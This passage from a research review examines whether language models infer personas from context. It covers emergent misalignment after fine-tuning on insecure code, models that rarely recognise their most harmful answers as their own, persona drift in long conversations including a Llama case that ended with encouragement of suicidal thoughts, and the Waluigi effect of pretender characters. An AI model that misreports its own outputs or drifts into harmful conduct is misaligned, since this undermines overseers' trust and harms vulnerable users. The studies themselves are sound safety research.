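| Risky finance, extreme sports, bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

If all six models had adopted the same malicious character, they should describe themselves in similar ways. When the researchers showed the insecure-code model one of its own answers beside an alternative, it identified its harmless answers as its own 97% of the time, but its most harmful ones only 14% of the time.

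A defender of the Bayesian account could say that the last three models inferred a villain who lies, or someone incompetent who means well. A programmer who hides flaws in code might well deny it, but it is less obvious why bad legal advice should suggest a liar when bad medical advice does not. Because a villain can be honest or dishonest, the account fits whether a model admits to being misaligned or denies it, unless someone predicts in advance which data will produce which kind of villain. Weckauff and colleagues suggest instead that some training data changes the traits behind harmful behaviour without much changing those behind self-description. That explanation fits the results, but accepting it means giving up the idea that one character controls both.

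A model can also take on a persona's manner without its convictions. Models that Sturgeon and colleagues trained to adopt historical personas gave the right identity 98.4% of the time. The researchers then had the Llama version assert something false that the person would have believed, and told it that many experts disagreed. It defended the claim 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for true claims the person would have accepted and 0.5% for false ones they would have rejected. It reasoned consistently from the false beliefs in 34.5% of follow-up questions. The Llama model with emergent misalignment defended its false claims 56% of the time and reasoned from them 82% of the time. A more intensive method of training historical characters raised the defence rate to 62.3%, so training can strengthen the commitment.

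A Bayesian could reply that the model inferred an assistant playing Darwin rather than Darwin himself, since the prompt asked for a performance and an actor can speak lines without believing them. But any trait that failed to change could then be attributed to the actor, so testing this reply requires a way to separate the actor from the character. One option is to give a base model the opening of a letter from the 1870s, with no assistant and no request to play a part. If the model has inferred the letter's author, the rest of the letter should defend that author's mistaken beliefs and reason from them.

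## Do models treat their own words as evidence about who they are?

In a long conversation, the model has written much of its own context. Like the invented patients in the clinical-trial example, the words it wrote contain no new information about the outside world, because the model sampled them from its own predictions. Whether the model should update on them depends on what they are meant to be evidence of.

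### The prize and the frog

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use two boxes to explain the problem. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't show what the expert knew beforehand.

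When the model only predicts the expert's choices, its predictions are correct. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, and once the expert opens box 1, it can give a probability of 1 to the prize being there. If the model has to choose instead, it might draw box 1 at random from its own predictions. That choice enters its context looking just like one of the expert's, so Bayes' rule again gives a probability of 1 to the prize being in box 1, even though the prize is there only half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

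Their solution is to treat the model's own choice as an intervention. An intervention sets a variable from outside, so its value carries no evidence about its usual causes. Write $\theta$ for the location of the prize, $a$ for the chosen box, $o$ for what is inside it, and $\text{do}(a)$ for a choice treated as an intervention. The two posteriors after the box is opened are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

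$$P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The term $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that the expert would have chosen this box, drops out. The model still updates on the box's contents, but until it sees them, each box keeps its probability of 1/2.

Feedback doesn't always correct the delusion. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines, where the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Their fallible expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In one run of 20 rounds, a program that conditioned on its own choices played machine 3 nineteen times, although it paid out only five times. Each time the program chose machine 3, the odds that it was the best, against any other machine, rose by a factor of 6, while a failure to pay divided them by only 3, so each losing play doubled the odds. The program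 settled on the best machine in only one of three runs with conditioning, but in all three with intervention.

### A clinical term that the model chose

Suppose a program drafts messages for someone whose profession it doesn't know, and it starts with the usual prior of 0.2 that the person is a physician. Its first draft contains the clinical term. If the program conditions on the draft, the probability of a physician rises to 0.6. If it treats the draft as an intervention, the probability stays at 0.2, because the person's profession didn't influence the choice of words.

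If the person sends $x_1$, the program writes $x_2$ and the person answers with $x_3$, the posterior for a persona $z$ should be

$$P(z \mid x_1, \text{do}(x_2), x_3) \propto P(z)\,P(x_1 \mid z)\,P(x_3 \mid z, x_1, x_2)$$

The person's answer still counts, and it depends on the draft. Someone who asks what the term means is probably not a physician.

A language model doesn't automatically distinguish its own words from other text. For a given context, the network returns the same probabilities whoever wrote the text. It can treat its own words differently only if training has taught it to use the speaker labels in chat formats. The documents a base model continues usually have no such labels.

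The distinction matters less when there is plenty of other evidence. If the person has already sent three messages with the term, the probability of a physician is 0.98, and conditioning on the program's own use of the term raises it only to 0.997.

### How sampling locks in a character

If the model writes every message itself, conditions on each one, and samples from its unaltered probabilities, the average posterior for a physician stays at 0.2, as the martingale property requires. But in individual conversations, the posterior soon moves toward 0 or 1. After ten messages, it is above 0.95 in about 17% of conversations and below 0.05 in about 75%. The randomly sampled early messages determine which character the rest will express.

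Developers often change the probabilities before sampling with a setting called temperature. A temperature of $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one, so a low temperature shifts probability towards the most likely options. The next table treats each message as a single draw.

| Sampling method | Probability of the term in the first message | Average posterior for physician afterwards |
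|---|---|---|
| Always the likelier message | 0 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Unaltered | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Always choosing the likelier message lowers the posterior from 0.2 to 0.1, then to about 0.05. The posterior falls even from 0.6, where a physician is the better guess. The term has a probability of only 0.40 there, so the model leaves it out and the posterior drops to 0.4. Above 0.8, the model includes the term and the posterior rises. After two messages with the term, for example, the model will use it in every later message, which exaggerates how a physician writes.

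Real models sample tokens, so these figures don't carry over directly.

### When is conditioning a mistake?

Conditioning is correct if the task is to produce a document that looks as if one person wrote it. In the physician example, 8% of writers use the term in both of their first two messages. A model that conditions on its first message matches this rate (0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08). A model that treats its first message as an intervention uses the term in both messages only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so its messages would read as if a different person had written each one.

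Fiction gives a model another reason to condition on its own words. Ortega and colleagues point out that the right answer depends on what causes what. If opening a box caused the prize to be there, choosing box 1 would establish that the prize was in box 1. Similarly, a novelist who writes that the narrator reached for her stethoscope makes her a doctor, because, as in Andreas's rutabaga example, the narrator had no hidden profession that the sentence could contradict.

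Conditioning on a model's own words goes wrong when those words are supposed to reflect something outside the text. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Its context then includes a statement that Maxwell is the author. In the training text, people who wrote such statements had usually seen the paper, so the model may treat its guess as fact.

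An assistant falls somewhere between the narrator and the paper. The text so far can set its tone, but its ability to add numbers depends on the network, which doesn't get worse after a mistake. A reader of the transcript should trust the assistant's arithmetic less after seeing a mistake, but a network that treated the mistake as an intervention would be just as accurate on the next sum.

### Do errors breed errors?

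Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a simple task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They replaced the models' earlier answers with a set in which a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so an old error couldn't make a later answer wrong just by carrying over into the new total.

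The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were. This was true even of models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models drift towards an error-prone personality. Conditioning predicts this drift, because a transcript full of wrong totals is good evidence of a careless speaker.

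However, the models could have been copying the errors without inferring anything about a speaker. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that failed attempts in the context reduced the performance of 11 models on eight reasoning tasks by 10 to 20%, and that the new errors were similar in structure to the old ones. A careless speaker should make many kinds of mistakes, so repeating one kind looks more like copying. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could fill the history with arithmetic errors and test the model on spelling.

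*Pigeonholing* (2026) shows that mistakes in a model's earlier turns can override what it would otherwise answer. It tested Gemma 2 9B on difficult science questions with and without such mistakes. With two mistakes, the correlation across questions between the model's accuracy in the two conditions was 0.30. With ten, it was about zero, so the model did no better on the questions it normally answered well than on the others.

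Other experiments suggest that models often recover from errors inserted into their reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered one step in a correct chain of reasoning and made the model continue. The model reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45.3% of cases, corrected the error in 26.9%, and carried it through to the answer in 27.8%. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), inserted errors reduced success by an average of 78.1% in models with under 30 billion parameters and 41.7% in larger ones. DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason at length, recovered much better than the rest.

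Sinha and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models when they reasoned in writing before each answer, even if every earlier answer was wrong. They suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, may have made the models less likely to continue the pattern in the context. Or the models may have worked out each turn afresh, since their written reasoning didn't refer to the earlier answers. Removing the history also reduced the effect in models that didn't reason first, which supports the second explanation. If that explanation is right, the models avoid the effect by ignoring their earlier mistakes, not by having learned that those mistakes carry no evidence.

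Written reasoning can also introduce a delusion. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) inserted a sentence into a model's reasoning about which move to make on a grid, stating that the model had double-checked and that its second choice was correct. The model switched to that move every time if it had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if it had given it 0.95 or more. To cause a switch at 0.95 or more, the sentence had to change the odds between the two moves by a factor of at least 19. People who write that they have double-checked usually have, so the sentence might justify that large a change in ordinary text. But no check had taken place here, just as nobody had looked for the prize before the model chose a box.

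### The same words from different speakers

A model that distinguished its own words and treated them as interventions should respond differently when the same words come from someone else. Several experiments have compared the two cases, and the differences they found are mostly the opposite of what such a model would show.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then asked for a final answer, sometimes showing the model its first answer and sometimes hiding it. Most versions of the second prompt also included advice from another, fictitious model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first one was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. The first answer gave Gemma no new information, so seeing it should have made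 no difference. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the first answer came from another model, the gap almost vanished, with rates of 33.2% and 31.3%. Another model's answer should have had more influence than Gemma's own, because it might have contained new information.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. The 14 models that don't reason at length had an average "blind spot" of 64.5%, which is the relative drop in accuracy when the error is in the model's reply instead of the user's message. A drop of that size would take a model from 80% accuracy to 28%.

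Tsui traces the model's apparent excessive trust in its own words to the training data. Typical collections of example replies contain almost no words such as "wait" or "however" that introduce a correction, whereas collections written by reasoning models contain many. Training on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%, and adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. So the models may have learned, accurately, that assistants in their training data rarely contradict themselves mid-reply. Tsui also notes that the design can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears, because a new turn follows the user's error but not the model's own.

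The effect was much smaller for errors that models had made naturally. When Tsui moved these into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them, perhaps because they didn't know the right answer to many of the rest. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, likewise found that models judged text more favourably when it appeared in their own turn, especially if they had actually written it. Simply telling the models that they had written the text had little effect.

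*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) comes closer to testing inference about a persona. Armstrong prompts a model to answer an opinion survey as a randomly chosen adult. He inserts "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measures the effect on the model's answer to another question on the same subject. Conditioning on the inserted answer is correct here, because the respondent is fictional and one opinion is evidence about the others. The test covered 22 models and used 3,600 ordered pairs of questions about 120 subjects.

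The inserted answer changed the next one in every model, but not in a consistent direction. An inserted "Yes" made a "Yes" to the next question more likely in 12% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model. In the three cases where Armstrong tested a base model and its post-trained version, the share fell from 63% to 44%, 74% to 52% and 93% to 48% after post-training. Some pairs should show a negative effect, since someone who calls chess a sport may be less inclined to call it mainly a hobby. That doesn't explain the differences between models, because the public's opinions go together in the same way whichever model is answering.

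The results for one version of Qwen3 4B are especially hard to explain as inference about a respondent. A first "Yes" made a second one more likely for 12% of pairs under the survey prompt, but for 81% when the prompt described a helpful assistant. It is hard to think of a population in which people who agree with one statement about a subject are less likely to agree with nearly all the others, even though an assistant and a member of the public might hold different combinations of opinions.

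### Essays written to order

People also seem to infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, as the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in a theory described in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026). If they do so sensibly, an essay they were told to write should change their attitudes less than one they chose to write, just as insecure code is weaker evidence about a programmer when the client asked for it.

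Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried this with GPT-4o, now an old model. They had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, then told it to ignore the essay and rate him. In some runs they assigned the side. In others they told GPT-4o that it could choose freely, but that an essay on one particular side would be more useful. Ratings after pro-Putin and anti-Putin essays differed by 1.76 standard deviations when GPT-4o had no choice and by 2.32 when it was told it could choose.

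Lehr and colleagues take the effect of choice as a sign of something like a human self. Inference about the writer predicts an effect in the same direction without assuming such a self, but it predicts the size less well. About three quarters of the gap remained even when the model's orders fully explained why it wrote the essay. Much of the shift may have come from having a one-sided text in the context, whoever wrote it. Lehr and colleagues could have measured this by showing GPT-4o the same essays as someone else's work, but they didn't. The effect may also depend on the set-up, because *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* found no shift in any of its simulated experiments with a minimal language-model participant.

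### Does training on its own output help?

Douglas and colleagues describe a second problem, which they call predictor-policy incoherence. A model can mispredict its own future choices because it bases the prediction on how the people it learned from chose. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. The model learns from players who choose at random and then has to play as a winner would.

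Among random players, a quarter of those who start with a diamond go on to win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. Winners are twice as likely to have started with a heart as with a diamond, so the model starts with a heart two thirds of the time. But if it started with a diamond, it would continue as a winner would, choosing two more diamonds and winning for certain. The model usually avoids the diamond, the best opening, because most players who started with it went on to play badly. The same problem could affect a persona if a model avoided an ambitious opening to a proof because the students who try it usually get stuck.

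Retraining the model on its own winning games solves the problem. Each round of training doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that in any finite game of this general kind, repeating the process leads to the best possible strategy, provided the model starts by giving every move some chance.

Douglas and colleagues tested the remedy for self-delusion on a padlock with 15 switches. The expert players knew the whole code, but a small network trained on their games could learn the settings of only ten switches, because the other five changed from game to game. The network still predicted that the lock would open after its own guesses, as it always had for the experts. The researchers then trained it on its own games, with the failures labelled. The gap between its predictions and the true results, measured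 by KL divergence, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The training had taught the network to recognise when it was guessing, but its success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

A second experiment, on noughts and crosses, had less consistent results. Two rounds of training on its own games raised a network's average score when playing first from 0.71 to 0.83, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. But the measure of incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 after the first round, then rose to 4.63 after the second. The theorem only guarantees that it falls in the long run. The networks in both experiments were tiny, and neither was a language model.

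Training language models on their own mistakes appears to matter. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to correct artificial errors. The models improved little at correcting themselves, largely because their real errors were different. Even when a model noticed an error of its own, it often repeated the mistake.

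But training a model on its own output can also make it worse. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), models that trained repeatedly on answers they had generated became less accurate on the examples they had got wrong. Ortega and colleagues had warned that a model which relearns from its own text will only confirm its biases. Their proposal needs an expert who knows the hidden facts and can say, after each of the model's actions, what they would have done instead. Douglas and colleagues replace the expert with a padlock, which opens or stays shut regardless of what the network predicted.

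Arithmetic has an outside check of this kind, so training could teach an assistant that an earlier mistake is not evidence about the next sum. It is much less clear what result could teach it how much a sarcastic second message should affect the tenth.

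## Why do personas drift in long conversations?

If a developer tells a model to play a vampire, it may sound like one for the first few replies and like an ordinary assistant fifty replies later, though nobody asked it to stop. Researchers call this persona drift. A Bayesian reader who has identified a speaker should become less sure only if something in the conversation gives a reason for doubt, so the cause of the drift matters at least as much as its size.

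To measure drift, researchers usually ask the same questions at several points in a conversation. *SPASM* (2026), which generates conversations between simulated people, turns each answer into a vector representing its meaning and measures its distance from the answer given before the conversation began. Both drift and sensible change can increase this distance, since a character who has just been talking about her divorce should describe her worries differently. The distance also doesn't show what the character has changed into, which is often the best clue to the cause.

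### Four possible causes

A model that follows Bayes' rule could still drift if the conversation provides new evidence about who is speaking. Suppose the instructions make Gaston, the conceited hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, 99 times as likely to be the speaker as the default assistant. If each request for a recipe or a travel plan is 1.5 times as likely in a conversation with the assistant as in one with Gaston, the assistant becomes the more likely speaker after twelve requests. This evidence has to come from the user, because a coherent model's own replies, if sampled from its unaltered predictions, leave its probability for each speaker unchanged on average.

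One possible mechanical explanation is that attention to the persona description fades as the conversation gets longer. A transformer computes each new token from a weighted mixture of information about earlier tokens, and the weights, called attention, add up to one. If every token had the same weight, a 200-token persona description would get 20% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens and 0.2% in one of 100,000.

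The model might also return to its default character, which post-training has made much easier to produce than any other. Or it might imitate its conversation partner, since neighbouring passages of ordinary text tend to share a style.

| Cause | Adding neutral filler | Repeating the instructions | Changing the partner | Where the persona ends up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | No effect | Little effect | Matters if the partner's words are evidence about the speaker | Wherever the evidence points |
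| Fading attention | Weakens the persona | Restores it | No effect at equal length | What the model does without instructions |
| Return to default | May weaken the persona | Restores it for a while | No effect | The default assistant |
| Imitation | No effect | Little effect | Changes the persona | Close to the partner |

These causes can overlap. Fading attention would explain why the instructions lose their influence, and the default character would explain what replaces them.

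Neutral filler leaves the posterior unchanged only if the reader assumes that the speaker stays the same. In the shared-account example, where the writer may change, a reader who starts certain that the writer is a physician would be 65% sure after two uninformative messages and 25% sure after ten. But a system prompt that assigns one persona for the whole conversation gives no reason to expect a new speaker.

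### A hundred rounds in character

In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues tested seven models, from Gemma 3 4B to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They put one of eight fictional characters, including Gaston and the vampire Lestat, in the system prompt and ran conversations of more than 100 rounds. In persona-directed conversations, the user interviewed the character about topics such as its childhood and fears. In goal-oriented conversations, the user sent queries that real people had put to language models, such as a request for a shortbread recipe.

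Another model scored each reply for knowledge, style and staying in character. The researchers cut every conversation at several points and added test questions there, so the tests couldn't influence the rest of the conversation. As a baseline, they ran the same conversations without a persona.

In goal-oriented conversations, the replies were significantly less faithful to the character by round 7 and never recovered. In persona-directed conversations, faithfulness fell significantly only in the final rounds. The difference remained when the researchers compared conversations with the same number of tokens, so length alone can't explain it. Evidence from the user's messages can explain it, because a request for a recipe suggests that an assistant is replying, while a question about childhood suggests a character.

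The answers to test questions about the character's own life are harder to explain this way. Their quality fell in both kinds of conversation, with no significant difference between them, yet a Bayesian reader should be at least as sure of the character after a hundred rounds of interview as before. The models also always chose the most likely next token, which in the physician example strengthens a character who is already likely enough. Fading attention or a return to the default fits this result better.

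Several other measures also suggest that models drift towards their baseline, meaning how they behave with no persona. On a personality questionnaire, their answers moved away from the character's known traits and towards the baseline traits. The number of word patterns that distinguished persona replies from baseline replies fell by 41%. Models in character also refused more harmful requests as the conversation went on, approaching the baseline refusal rate. After 102 rounds as Lestat, Gemma 3 27B declined to answer a question about crack cocaine and described itself as an AI assistant.

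One result doesn't fit a simple return to the default. In persona-directed conversations, the models refused more and more harmless questions. Models without a persona refused fewer of them, so a return to the default should have reduced these refusals.

Larger models lost less of their persona, but even the largest lost a significant amount. No conversation exceeded a model's context limit, so the persona description was always available. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the description's effect until the model's strong habits from training take over. This explanation combines fading attention with a return to the default.

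### Characters that nobody assigned

An earlier experiment found the opposite effect of size, with larger models generally drifting more. In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model discuss 36 personal themes, such as friendship and regret. They tested nine models, all since superseded, and gave each one 14 psychological questionnaires, with 40 scales in total, after the 12th, 24th and last themes. With no assigned persona, Llama 3.1 8B showed no significant change on 23 scales, compared with 6 for the 70-billion-parameter version, 7 for the 405-billion version and 5 for GPT-4o.

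In the transcripts, small models tended to explain each theme as an AI would, while large ones invented memories and relationships for themselves. Choi and colleagues argue that these inventions then shaped later answers. Conditioning on such details is reasonable, as it was for the narrator with the stethoscope. The larger models may therefore have drifted more because they were still settling on a character.

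This could reconcile the two findings about size, since *Persistent Personas?* specified every character in advance. But specifying a character didn't reliably help here. Depending on the type of persona, it raised the number of stable scales for the largest Llama from 7 to 10 or 16, but changed the number for GPT-4o from 5 to 2 or 6. These counts are also a crude measure of stability, because a noisy scale can change a lot without the change being statistically significant.

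### The Assistant Axis

A model can also drift away from its default character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in models' activations that measures how close the current character is to the usual assistant. They prompted Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected up to 1,200 replies for each. They then averaged the activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the average for the model's ordinary replies minus the average over all roles.

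The axis closely matches the direction along which the roles differ most. Reviewers and consultants are at one end, and bards, ghosts and hermits are at the other. The order of the roles along that direction is almost the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. During coding and writing tasks, the three models stayed near the assistant end. They moved far from it when the user confided emotional problems or pressed them about AI consciousness. In one case, Llama began by describing itself as a helpful tool and ended by encouraging a user's suicidal thoughts.

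These conversations had no system prompt, so the models had no initial instructions to lose track of. The models also moved away from the default character, not back towards it. The remaining explanations are new evidence and imitation. The model might treat an intimate conversation as evidence that the speaker is a close friend, or it might just be matching the user's emotional tone.

The latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the reply's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply. For a Bayesian reader's log odds, each message should determine the change, while the position should reflect the whole conversation. The figures look more like what a model would produce if it responded afresh to each message. Such a model could produce the 10% figure if the positions of consecutive replies had a correlation of 0.8, because the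 latest reply's position would then explain (1 − 0.8)/2, or 10%, of the variation in the changes.

This is only moderate evidence against accumulated inference. Someone in distress sends similar messages throughout a conversation, so the latest message also contains information about the earlier ones. Nobody has shown that position on the axis tracks log odds. The same assistant should also write differently to a grieving user than to a programmer, so some of the movement along the axis may not be a change of character.

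To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers limited how far the activations could move along it. If $h$ is the activation at one layer, $v$ the axis and $\tau$ the lowest permitted value, they replaced $h$ with

$$h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

With $v$ scaled to length one, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position on the axis. If the limit is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2 units along the axis. If the position is already above 5, it changes nothing. Applied at several layers, this method cut harmful replies to prompts that assigned harmful personas by nearly 60%, without reducing overall performance on four tests of ability. When the researchers replayed the troubling conversations with the same user messages and the limit applied, the models suggested contact with other people instead of encouraging isolation. So movement along the axis contributes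 to the bad behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show whether evidence or imitation causes that movement.

### Does attention to the instructions fade?

The best-known evidence for fading attention comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other under different system prompts, such as instructions to always reply in French or to be very happy. At each round, they replaced the partner's message with a test question and scored the answer with a short program. The model followed its own prompt significantly less within eight rounds.

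Li and colleagues also measured how much attention went to the system prompt, though they used a smaller version of Llama 2 and illustrate the result with a single attention head. The prompt's share of attention stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply when the next turn began. If the share fell only because the conversation was getting longer, it would also have fallen smoothly during replies. Li and colleagues suggest a geometric explanation, in which the model's own words stay close to the directions in activation space that the prompt already occupies, while its conversation partner's words introduce new directions. If that is right, a long message from the partner should weaken the prompt's influence more than an equally long reply from the model.

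They acknowledge that this shows only that attention and adherence fall together. They then increased the prompt's share of attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1, and reduced the other shares so that the total stayed the same. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model then followed its prompt better but scored somewhat lower on a general knowledge test.

This intervention shows that attention to the instructions affects the persona, but not that fading attention caused the drift. Extra attention should strengthen the instructions' effect regardless of what had weakened it. Relative to repeating the prompt, the method also performed best early in the conversation, when attention had had the least time to fade. And less attention to the prompt needn't mean less certainty about the persona, because a model can also infer its persona from its own recent replies.

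### Text that says nothing about the speaker

Neutral filler should distinguish the effect of fading attention from that of new evidence, but the clearest experiments test facts and exam questions instead of personas. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives models a false statement about a country's capital and then asks for the capital. Inserting 128 tokens of unrelated biology prose before the question reduced the probability of the false answer by 28.2 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and 38.8 in a small Ministral 3 base model. These models fell back on what they had learned in training, as they would if attention to the statement had faded.

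In Pythia models with more than a billion parameters, the same kind of prose had the opposite effect, raising reliance on the context by up to 63.8 points. Biology prose provides no evidence about capitals, so Bayes' rule doesn't predict either change. Fading attention explains the decrease in reliance but not the increase.

The filler doesn't have to contain words. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that blank space reduced models' performance on several tasks, though less in commercial models such as GPT-4o. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) used random characters as filler. One measure of the disturbance kept growing up to 10,000 tokens in GPT-5.4, but in GPT-5.5 it levelled off after 100, which is too early for steady dilution to explain.

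When the added text is relevant, its content seems to matter more than its length. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an experiment by Prasad, not yet peer-reviewed, with 80,433 trials on six models. Conversation length reliably affected sycophancy only in models with fewer than about 20 to 24 billion active parameters (those used for each token). Whether the earlier conversation leaned towards agreement or correction had a substantially larger effect. These results favour new evidence or imitation over fading attention as explanations for drift, at least in the larger models.

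### Reminders

Repeating the system prompt helped the Llama model that Li and colleagues tested, especially late in the conversation. Because repetition adds almost no new evidence, this result favours fading attention or a return to the default as the explanation for drift. It doesn't rule out inference, since a developer who keeps repeating an instruction probably wants it to take priority over whatever the user has said since.

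A reminder can also help for reasons unrelated to the persona. *ContextEcho* (2026), which studies long coding sessions, inserted a short exchange that reminded the model of its identity and demonstrated a format. Compliance on four strict formatting tasks rose by 8.1 percentage points. But a similar exchange that didn't mention the persona worked just as well, so the improvement isn't evidence that the reminder restored the persona.

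Where the instructions appear may matter as well as how recent they are. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines a fault in some agent programs, which lose the system prompt when a session resumes even though the persona is still visible in the conversation. It concludes that without the system prompt, the agent's identity comes to depend on the interaction that follows. A Bayesian reader should already be able to identify the speaker from a long record of in-character replies. But the system prompt also carries special authority, so removing it takes away that authority as well as a few sentences of evidence.

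### Partners and opinions

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the model gradually followed its own instructions less and began to behave as its partner had been instructed to. Its input included the partner's replies but not the partner's instructions. This is the clearest evidence for imitation, because neither fading attention nor a return to the default explains why the model would adopt its partner's behaviour in particular. A Bayesian reader might also adopt that behaviour if it inferred that everyone in the conversation spoke in the same style.

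Li and colleagues also tested a partner with no system prompt, and concluded that the partner's instructions didn't cause the drift. But the model could still be imitating its partner. A partner without instructions writes like the default assistant, so copying it looks the same as returning to the default.

Opinions can shift too. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to the same questions before and after they debated another model, heard it try to persuade them or read about a topic. The debates and persuasion were about moral dilemmas and safety, and the reading was about politics. The table gives the percentage of stated opinions that shifted.

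| Model | Debate | Persuasion with information | Persuasion with empathy | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 65.7 | 13.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 29.3 | 18.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 38.3 | 12.2 |

GPT-5 shifted most when its partner offered information, as we would expect if it was weighing evidence. GPT-OSS-120B shifted almost equally often under debate and all five persuasion techniques, which looks more like deference to a partner who disagrees. But the researchers varied the technique but not the strength of the arguments, so the similar rates don't prove the arguments had no effect.

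Length had no uniform effect either. In GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, stated opinions moved mostly in the early rounds of persuasion, while the actions the models chose continued to change. Longer reading of conservative texts generally produced larger shifts, but the shifts from progressive texts tended to appear early. Fading attention alone would not explain a difference between political texts of the same length. A change of opinion also isn't necessarily a change of persona, because an open-minded character can be persuaded without becoming a different one.

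An experimenter could separate the four causes more cleanly by continuing the same in-character conversation in three ways, all of equal length: with neutral prose, with requests that suit an assistant, and with a partner who has a strong and different voice. Each version could then end with one of the two reminders from *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026). The long one restates the whole persona, and the short one only tells the model to remember the persona in its system prompt. If the short reminder restored the character after neutral prose, the model must still have had the information but stopped using it, because that reminder describes no traits.

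## Are some personas easier to enter than to leave?

Models playing Gaston or Lestat tended to slide back towards the default assistant. In a well-known essay on the forum LessWrong, *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Cleo Nardo (2023) predicted a more worrying shift, from a well-behaved character to a badly behaved one, with no way back. Nardo named the effect after Waluigi, the evil counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's Mario games.

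### Two claims under one name

The weaker claim is that giving a model a trait makes the opposite trait easier to evoke. LessWrong's short reference entry *Waluigi Effect* uses the term in roughly this sense. Nardo gives several reasons for the effect. Rules tend to appear in text near examples of people breaking them, so a forum that bans talk of pink elephants probably has members who talk about them. Stories also pair heroes with villains who have the opposite traits. Once a text has described a character in detail, reversing the character's values takes very little extra information.

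Suppose that one character in a million sincerely holds some unusual set of opinions, and that one in ten million only pretends to. After reading a text that describes a character with those opinions, a reader might assign a probability of 0.9 to the character being sincere and 0.1 to the character pretending. The pretender is now a million times more probable than before, but still only one-ninth as probable as the sincere character. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a formal mechanism for this weaker claim, that a description can make a pretender more probable without favouring it over the sincere character. The paper treats a model as a combination of personas and examines how they change when training constrains the whole.

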